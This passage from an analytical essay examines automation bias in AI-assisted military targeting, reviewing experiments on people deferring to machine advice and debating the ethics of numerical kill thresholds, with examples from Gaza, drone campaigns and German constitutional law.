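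*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in training.

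People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict about half their answers, so if they rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Reliance on the AI also varied with people's background in the technology. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

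But their main measure counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows reliance more clearly than it shows bias. The participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart. They got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 50, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

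Both figures look low because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. Those rates still include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, cadets gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about 11 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent.

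This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The academy selects its students, and 72 per cent of these cadets were men, against 43 per cent of the public sample. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause.

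The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, though its advice was equally unreliable either way. Trusting the adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but an army could win the same trust for a poor system by calling it tested.

Advice can affect judgements about acceptable deaths as well as identification. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American cadets who had spent three months in a command simulation with a robot or human assistant. The cadets then chose between options that sacrificed different numbers of soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the assistant then recommended protecting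 civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

### The pull of a displayed score

People's estimates can also move towards a number they haven't decided to trust, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

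A risk score contains some information, so adjusting a judgement towards it isn't always a mistake. To isolate the score's effect on judgement, researchers have to change the score and keep the case the same. Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo did this in 2019 with profiles of criminal defendants, raising the computer's risk score for some participants and lowering it for others. Participants who saw the higher scores judged the same defendants to be more dangerous.

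Experts are also susceptible to a machine's errors. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. When that rating was correct, the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

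These results are worrying for targeting because they occurred even though the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them the whole time. An analyst who sees Christo's score of seven before his file may read six phone calls as contact with the enemy, whereas someone who saw the calls first might have thought they were with his cousins.

### When people reject good advice

The opposite failure, rejecting a machine's output when it should be trusted, is also well documented. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as another case of people rejecting a machine, though Aegis had left the crew to identify the type of aircraft.

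They also report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. This figure seems misleading because only about half the advice was correct, so the 229 rejections reported in 516 rounds would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch.

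Adding human review can make an AI system's decisions worse. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most useful where analysts have knowledge the software lacks, such as familiarity with the local dialect.

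An analyst who can only remove names from a target list may spare fighters by mistake, but he can't add civilians. His review can still harm civilians if commanders lower the threshold because they expect the review to catch the mistakes. In the second invented district, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 increased the number of civilians on the list from 2,100 to 6,600. Analysts would have to reject 68 per cent of those civilians to get back to 2,100. If they caught only one in ten, 5,940 would remain, and the army would have protected civilians much better by keeping the threshold at 80 with no review.

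### What laboratory tasks leave out

A real analyst may be more careful than a volunteer in these experiments because his mistakes can kill people, or he may have lost friends in the war and want the strike. He also works with colleagues, lawyers and a commander who may be asking why there are so few targets. None of the experiments put participants under that pressure or made them face consequences for refusing. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

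The experiments also used far more bad advice than any army would knowingly accept, so their results may be too pessimistic: people have good reason to trust a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. But people get worse at noticing mistakes when mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors as an army's software improves.

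Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks saw the evidence and answered before they received advice, whereas an analyst working through a list knows from the start that the software has marked everyone on it. The experiments also provide little evidence about what people overlook when software gives no warning, such as a child who is near a target but doesn't appear on the screen.

The laboratory results are good evidence that people can defer to unreliable advice about who is an enemy, but they don't provide an error rate for strikes in Gaza or Iran.

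### Who bears the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

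The case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows how an operator can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. The safety driver was looking at her phone and contributed to the death. Investigators criticised her, but also Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

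But the people nearest the weapon also escaped punishment after Flight 655 and the Kabul drone strike. Elish's term describes only one possible result of nominal approval. Another is that everyone escapes blame. The analyst says he followed procedure, his commander says a trained analyst approved the target, and the engineers say their software only made a recommendation.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says the main risk of military AI lies in how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. Jovchevski and colleagues think an analyst who could have checked but didn't bother was negligent. But they attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias, if the analyst's superiors gave him no realistic chance to check.

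On that view, most of the blame for an impossible workload belongs to the officers who set the number of targets, the staffing and the threshold. The analyst still bears some if he knows that his approval is meaningless and keeps giving it. Refusing may be hard during a war, but he can at least record that he hasn't verified the target. The Patriot crews of 2003 had less choice, because they had about a minute to decide and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

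### Making review more than a formality

One remedy is to make analysts reach their own judgement before they see the score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also disliked the designs that worked best. But Holbrook's volunteers judged first and still reversed themselves in most disagreements. A first judgement probably helps only if it rests on good evidence. A first judgement also leaves a record of how often the score changed the analyst's mind.

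Software could also show the evidence against its own recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss displays that either raise doubts about the data behind an output or present facts that point to a different conclusion. For Christo, the screen might show that the only road to the market passes the enemy base. They also propose prompts to make an analyst think, such as asking what the file would look like if the man were a shopkeeper. The proposals are for decisions without severe time pressure, and the researchers admit that too many warnings could overwhelm people or become routine.

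An explanation of a high score mostly lists reasons to believe it rather than evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues report studies in which explanations failed to stop people accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. Some of the cadets changed their minds twice, which suggests that the order of advice also matters, since a person may simply follow the latest advice. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations at the same time.

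Armies could plant known errors in the target lists that analysts review, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If an analyst rejects 30 of 50 planted civilians, his estimated detection rate is about 60 per cent, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted cases also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Jennifer Bahner and colleagues found that people who experienced automation failures during training checked the system's advice more, though this didn't eliminate overreliance on it. The planted people would have to be fictional, with no real address or phone, because somebody could otherwise be killed if an entry were left on the list by mistake.

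A limit on daily approvals would give analysts more time for each decision. An analyst who may approve no more than five people as targets in a ten-hour shift has up to two hours for each. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that lists workload and time pressure among the factors that influence automation bias, but that doesn't show what the right limit would be. Commanders might also treat five as a quota. A limit would be dangerous in air defence, where a crew may face more missiles in a minute than the limit would let it approve.

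*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining better design with training and organisational processes. Holding people accountable for their decisions is one such process, and it has some experimental support. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a different part of the job, such as a tracking task, didn't help. An army that holds its analysts accountable for how many targets they process should therefore not expect them to be careful about who the targets are.

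Written reasons could provide this kind of accountability if the army requires them for approvals as well as refusals. The form could require the analyst to give one fact that didn't contribute to the score and one that suggests the person is a civilian. The analyst should also be able to write that he ran out of time, and that answer should stop the strike.

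## Does killing by threshold cheapen human life?

The charge that thresholds cheapen life combines three claims. The first is that scoring people means judging them as members of a class and not as individuals. The second is that an army that accepts an error rate has given itself permission to kill a known share of innocent people. The third is that people who work with such numbers come to care less about those they kill. The first claim is true, but it applies to much of the killing in any modern war. The second is true if an army treats the error rate as an allowance to use up. The third is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

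### A person or a member of a class

Christof Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether such weapons can pick targets as well as people do and, if they can, whether they should. Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and former UN expert on unlawful killings, calls human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and accepts that machines might save lives. He still argues that they should not pick targets, even when the target is an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill.

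Heyns argues that dignity entitles each person to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Someone who programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance whether to kill a hypothetical person, without knowing what the facts will be when it fires. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which many lawyers consider a violation of the right to life because the legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and the judge can't consider the particular case. A rule that an army must strike everyone who scores seven or more has the same form.

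Heyns also thinks that killing in war should be legally permitted and that a human being should then judge whether it is warranted in the particular case. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could lawfully have shot down a damaged American bomber, but he escorted it to safety instead. A weapon that attacks whatever exceeds a threshold gives no one the chance to make such a decision.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argues that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement, so neither people nor states may delegate the power to start using lethal force to a machine or an "automated process". As Heyns explains the reasoning, people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they have no such authority to delegate. The phrase "automated process" could also cover an analyst who approves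 every name above the threshold without reading the files, since that approval is effectively automatic.

Neither argument rules out every threshold. Heyns would accept fairly distant human control, perhaps no more than the original programming and a chance to override the machine, provided people have real power to override it and enough time to do so. Christo's analyst had the power to reject him but only three minutes to find a reason, and by Heyns's test that time limit is more objectionable than the score of seven.

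Amanda Sharkey (2018), who also opposes autonomous weapons, doubts that dignity alone is a sufficient argument against them. She points out that other weapons and technologies compromise dignity too, and that the concept is ambiguous. She advises opponents to use several kinds of objection. That seems wise, since two people can agree that dignity matters and still disagree about whether a bomb dropped by a pilot respects it more than one dropped by a machine.

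In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics hold machines to a standard that human killing in war seldom meets. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area without aiming at anyone in particular, and the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can attack any submarine it finds. American drone crews have killed many people whose names they didn't know. Against the idea that a human killer feels the weight of the act, Heller quotes a soldier who compared killing people to "squashing an ant".

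He also denies that the machine decides anything. If a weapon fires whenever an image matches its database with a probability above 95 per cent, the people who set that rule have decided to kill whoever meets it. This argument should worry commanders, because it implies that whoever chose the 95 per cent threshold is responsible for the deaths that follow.

Heller shows that killing strangers as members of a class is nothing new. But his comparisons don't show that it is acceptable, and someone persuaded by Heyns could object to signature strikes as well. An enemy trench also differs from Christo's town because almost everyone in the trench is a soldier, so an artillery crew hardly needs to judge each man. A soldier's uniform puts him in a class too, but his own side chose it to mark its members, and he can surrender. Christo doesn't know what raised his score and has no way to contest it.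 Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz emphasize this helplessness in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They argue that the insult to dignity lies in how the target is selected, since a missile does the same damage whoever launches it.

Targeting Christo by his score is in one respect more individual than a barrage would be, because the score is based on his own calls and journeys. But it can still leave out everything that matters about him, such as why he made them.

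Heller's last reply is that an argument from dignity would forbid a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. He says that nobody can refute such a position, only accept or reject its premises. *Beyond the Ban*, which he wrote with Lena Trabucco, argues more bluntly that if machines ever comply with the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths over fewer because humans do the killing. Heyns answers that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival. But it is hard to believe that a shopkeeper would choose to die by a human mistake if a more accurate machine would have spared him. Dignity has more force when two methods would kill about the same number of civilians, and is then a good reason to prefer the one in which somebody reads the file.

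Many people share some of Heyns's discomfort. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were more likely to oppose that use, but their objection had little to do with their views on military AI in general. The public may therefore think a person's approval makes an important difference, though the survey didn't cover how much that person should know before approving.

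### A known share of innocent people

If nine in ten of the people an army marks are fighters, an officer can't say that any particular target is innocent, but he can estimate how many civilians the policy will kill. If each strike targets one marked person and the errors are independent, 44 strikes have a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one civilian. After 1,000 strikes, he should expect about 100 dead civilians. Critics say that commanders who know this and continue have agreed to kill 100 innocent people.

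After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the circumstances suggested that the hijackers would use it to kill people and no other defence would work. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that the federal government had no authority to pass such a law, and that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and the guarantee of human dignity.

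The government's defenders argued that the passengers were about to die anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects a life equally however long it will last, and that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could be sure, in the few minutes available, what was happening on board. But it accepted that the state could shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, because they had brought the danger on themselves and could end it.

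Heyns sees the law as another case of a legislature deciding in advance that a category of people may die. Critics of thresholds can make the same complaint. But the parallel is weaker than it seems, because the passengers were certainly innocent and the minister would have known it when he gave the order, whereas an army that targets a man believes he is probably a fighter. The judgment also concerned a crime in peacetime and left open what the state may do in a war.

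The passengers are more like the family next door to a target, whose deaths planners expect and count under a casualty allowance. If the German reasoning applied in full to armed conflict, it would forbid most air strikes in cities, no matter how accurately the targets were identified. Anyone convinced by the judgment therefore has a stronger objection to the casualty allowance than to the threshold.

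A puzzle about criminal trials bears more directly on the threshold. Suppose 25 prisoners are in a yard, and 24 of them kill a guard while the last one hides. The only witness is too far away to recognise anybody. Each prisoner is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, but most lawyers think no court should convict any of them on that evidence. If a court convicted all 25, it would know that one of them was innocent.

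Ordinary people seem to share this reluctance. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Gary Wells, participants put the chance that a particular company was responsible for a bus accident at about 80 per cent. They were much less willing to hold the company liable when that figure came from its share of local traffic than when it came from a witness who had been right 80 per cent of the time.

Philosophers have tried to explain what the statistics lack. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence needs a suitable causal connection to the particular act. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. A reliable witness probably wouldn't have accused an innocent man, but the fact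 that 24 of 25 prisoners joined the attack would count equally against the one who hid. They added that convicting on such evidence weakens the incentive to obey the law, because a prisoner who will be convicted merely for being in the yard gains nothing by hiding.

This test applies to the information behind a targeting score. If Christo's score of seven came only from his age, his street and his cousins, he would have the same score if he were a shopkeeper. Evidence that he was at a launch site on both nights when rockets were fired would be different, because a shopkeeper would probably have been at home. The point about incentives also applies to these scores. If a man can't lower his score by refusing to join the fighters, the army has given him no safety in return for staying out of the war.

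In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied to arguments of this kind that all evidence is ultimately about classes. A court trusts an eyewitness because people with good eyesight in good light are usually right. On this view, a witness and a score that are each right nine times in ten leave the same risk of error. Schauer is probably right that no sharp line separates the two kinds of evidence, but an army can still give less weight to evidence that a man could not have changed by behaving differently.

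Trials also differ from war because a conviction blames someone for a crime, whereas the law of war permits an army to kill a sleeping conscript who has done nothing wrong. The prisoners' complaint about being blamed for what others did therefore only partly applies to people targeted in war. A civilian wrongly identified as a target has a worse complaint, because the mistake kills him and can't be reversed.

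### Does stating the rate make it worse?

Every rule for using force allows some error. A patrol that fires whenever it is "reasonably certain" will sometimes kill a farmer by mistake. An army has an error rate whether or not it states one, and leaving it unstated does not help the farmer. Stating the rate seems more honest because it lets other people object to it, and doing so does not by itself wrong anyone new.

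That reply is right about the number but not about every way an army might use it. Suppose that a headquarters accepts an error rate of 10 per cent and improves its software until only 40 of the 1,000 people on its list are civilians. It could keep that list, or it could use the remaining margin to add 150 people, half of them civilians. The list would then meet the limit exactly, with 115 civilians among 1,150 names, but the number of civilians marked would have nearly tripled.

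In the second case, people have come to treat the error rate as permission to make that proportion of errors. An investigator could tell the two cases apart by checking what happens to the threshold when accuracy improves.

Some evidence from civilian life suggests that people can treat a stated penalty as a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine, and lateness there roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have felt they were now paying for her time. Killing a civilian is nothing like being late, and armies don't usually pay a fixed fine for each mistake. The experiment only shows that attaching a number to a wrong can weaken the shame that restrained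 people.

The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely when the companies had calculated the value of the lives at risk before deciding against a safety improvement. A company that had never considered the risk could be punished less severely. Military lawyers may advise commanders not to write a threshold down for the same reason. Anyone who wants armies to state their error rates should therefore avoid condemning them simply for doing so.

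The comparison with everyday risks is also weak in another way. A government that approves a vaccine knows that it may kill a few people, but each person who takes it can expect to benefit. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick uses this expected benefit to explain how such a policy can be justified to everyone, including those it will turn out to harm. A threshold for killing usually can't be justified this way, because Christo bears the risk of a false positive while most of the benefit goes to the soldiers and civilians on the other side. He might benefit if the fighters threaten him too, or if the alternative is an artillery barrage on his street. Otherwise the army needs a justification that doesn't depend on any benefit to him, and the fact that all policies involve risk isn't enough.

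### Do the numbers numb people?

Renic and Schwarz argue from history that systems of killing weaken restraint. They borrow three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied massacres. Authorization means people feel less responsible because someone above them approved the violence. Routinization means they concentrate on doing the task well and stop asking what it is for. Dehumanization deprives the victims of their status as people, and can leave the perpetrators feeling like parts of a machine.

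They find all three in autonomous weapons. Operators defer to a machine whose workings they don't understand, rather than to a superior's order. The work is divided among so many engineers, analysts and commanders that nobody has much occasion to object. The target appears as a pattern in data. They quote an unnamed American intelligence source on the drone campaign, who said that to an analyst a hunted man was just a "selector", and that colleagues didn't even use his name.

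Renic and Schwarz's main example from conventional war is Vietnam, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his staff measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units under pressure to produce bodies counted many civilians as fighters, and an American medic, Wayne Smith, recalled "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz also discuss colonial massacres and the Holocaust, but they say explicitly that they don't consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to either. They claim only that similar processes are at work.

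The history is a serious warning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a threshold. The body count in Vietnam rewarded killing, whereas a threshold forbids some of it, so Vietnam is better evidence about quotas and about what happens when a headquarters judges a threshold by the number of targets it produces. Renic and Schwarz also chose cases in which systems went badly wrong. To test whether systems generally make killing worse, researchers would need to compare wars fought with them to similar wars fought less systematically, some of which were extremely cruel.

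Psychologists have more controlled evidence on how people respond to large numbers of victims. Paul Slovic calls the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows "psychic numbing". In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk from a disease, and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Each life seemed to count for less when more people were in danger.

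Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic tested the effect with real money in 2007. People who had just earned $5 for a survey could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics reduced generosity towards Rokia. In another experiment in the series, people who did calculations first gave her about half as much as people who first answered questions about their feelings.

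These results are worrying because staff at a targeting headquarters spend all day doing calculations about people they never meet. But giving away less of a windfall is very different from approving a death. Strong feelings also don't reliably protect civilians, since an officer who has just lost a friend may be angry enough to take less care to spare them.

A third study suggests that the wording of a risk affects decisions. In 2000 Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. When told that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of becoming violent, 21 per cent refused. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41 per cent refused, perhaps because they pictured the 20. An army might use this by replacing "10 per cent error" on a slide with "about 100 of these 1,000 people are civilians". But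 the same technique could have the opposite effect if an analyst read "90 out of 100 men like this are fighters" and pictured the 90.

Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people stop their conscience from interfering with what they do, such as using gentle words for it, sharing out the responsibility or thinking of the victims as less than human. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 1975, students who believed they were setting the strength of electric shocks chose stronger ones if they had overheard someone describe the recipients as animals. They also chose stronger shocks if they thought each one would be an average of several people's settings, so that nobody was fully responsible for it. Responsibility is divided in a somewhat similar way when a strike depends on a score, an analyst and a commander.

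In a 2005 study, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed staff at prisons in three southern American states. Members of the execution teams showed more moral disengagement than guards who took no part, while staff who comforted the prisoners and their families showed less. Carrying out executions may make people disengage, or people who already found it easy to disengage may have been more willing to join the teams. Staff were surveyed only once, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

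The claim that thresholds themselves make people care less is an inference from related research, because none of these studies tested a threshold for killing. Slovic's participants saw numbers of victims, and Bandura's experiments dealt with labels and shared responsibility. The experiments on automation bias measured whether people followed advice, not whether they cared about the consequences. Jungherr and colleagues varied how deadly a system was and how much control people had.

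The critics' claim would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same fictional files, randomly assign them different standards, such as "reasonable certainty", 0.9 or 0.99, and record how long they spent on each file and how many civilians they spared. Afterwards, researchers could tell each officer that one of the people he had approved as targets was a civilian, and see how he explained it. If officers given a numerical standard more often said only that mistakes were within the expected rate, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

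### What a threshold can protect people from

People also kill civilians by mistake when they use no numerical threshold. Renic and Schwarz themselves note that close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification. Trabucco and Heller report that in the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. They blame heat, noise, lack of sleep and fear, and they describe experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

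Much of that evidence comes from combat, where a patrol can't consult a probability score. Trabucco and Heller also admit that nobody has systematically compared how well machines and soldiers obey the law of war. But officers who choose targets at a headquarters get tired and angry too, and they have time to apply a rule.

A threshold can protect civilians from such officers because a commander can change it for everybody at once. In the second invented district, raising the threshold from 80 to 90 reduces the number of civilians on the list from 2,100 to 560, but also leaves 4,460 more fighters off it. A commander could put that change into effect by the evening with one order, but could not make every analyst in the army that much more careful in the same time.

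A numerical threshold also makes unequal treatment visible. If one brigade strikes at a score of 70 and its neighbour at 90, a general can ask why civilians in one valley have less protection than those in the next. With a verbal standard, both brigades could report that they were reasonably certain. An auditor can check whether each brigade kept to its threshold, and a junior officer can use it to refuse an impatient superior, since it is much easier to tell a colonel that a target scored 82 and the minimum is 90 than to say "I'm not convinced".

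This matters most after an attack, when officers who are normally cautious may want revenge. A government can choose its threshold in calmer times and make it hard to lower, for instance by requiring a minister's approval and a delay of several days before a reduction applies to planned strikes. Increases could take effect immediately. Without these restrictions, a commander could endanger thousands of people by lowering the threshold with a single order, as easily as raising it could protect them.

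### Which came first?

Most people who say that relying on numbers loosens restraint have the war in Gaza in mind. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy says that rating systems let the authorities justify Palestinians' deaths "based on a statistic". She says violence has increased since Israel began to rely on them. The technology writer Brian Merchant puts more of the blame on commanders. He told the magazine that AI gives militaries a rationale for an agenda "they already had" or want a pretext for.

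The timing supports Merchant's view, because the permissive orders described by the New York Times came before the army reportedly began to rely on Lavender's lists. Shtaya observed that violence and the systems grew together, which is compatible with this view because an army preparing for more violence may also buy more software.

But the sequence of events in October doesn't rule out that the scores contributed. Israel had already used a scoring system in 2021, and years of ranking people could have made officers more willing to give the order when the attack came. Scores can also matter without changing anybody's attitude, because an order to pursue tens of thousands of junior fighters would have had little effect if the army could find only a few hundred of them.

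The American drone campaign offers some support for the view that an efficient system weakens restraint. Barack Obama said that its machinery had started "becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice". He was well placed to know, but he also had a reason to emphasise his reforms. He was also describing the whole apparatus of drones, surveillance and secrecy, so his remarks don't show what any threshold contributed.

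Dated records would settle part of the question. If an army's log shows that each reduction in the threshold followed an order for more targets, commanders were using the number to carry out a decision they had already made. If analysts began approving weaker cases soon after the scores arrived, with no new orders and no new attack, the scores would be the more likely cause. Meeting minutes might also show whether anyone had argued for a stricter rule and lost to someone who cited the precision figure.

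A staggered introduction would be better still. Suppose two brigades work under the same orders and only one receives scoring software. Each reviews files that include 100 invented civilians, and each rejects 60 of them as targets before the change. Six months later, the brigade with scores rejects only 30, while the other still rejects about 60. That would suggest that the scores had weakened its judgement. If both had fallen to 30, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as anger or pressure from above. If the brigade with scores still rejected 60 but was striking five times as many people, the software would have increased the killing without making the reviewers more careless.

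The brigades would have to be similar at the start, and the army would have to avoid giving the software first to the one fighting hardest. The rules would also have to stay the same throughout, which they didn't in Somalia. An army could run the comparison in an exercise, where nobody would die, but an exercise can't reproduce the grief and anger of October 2023.
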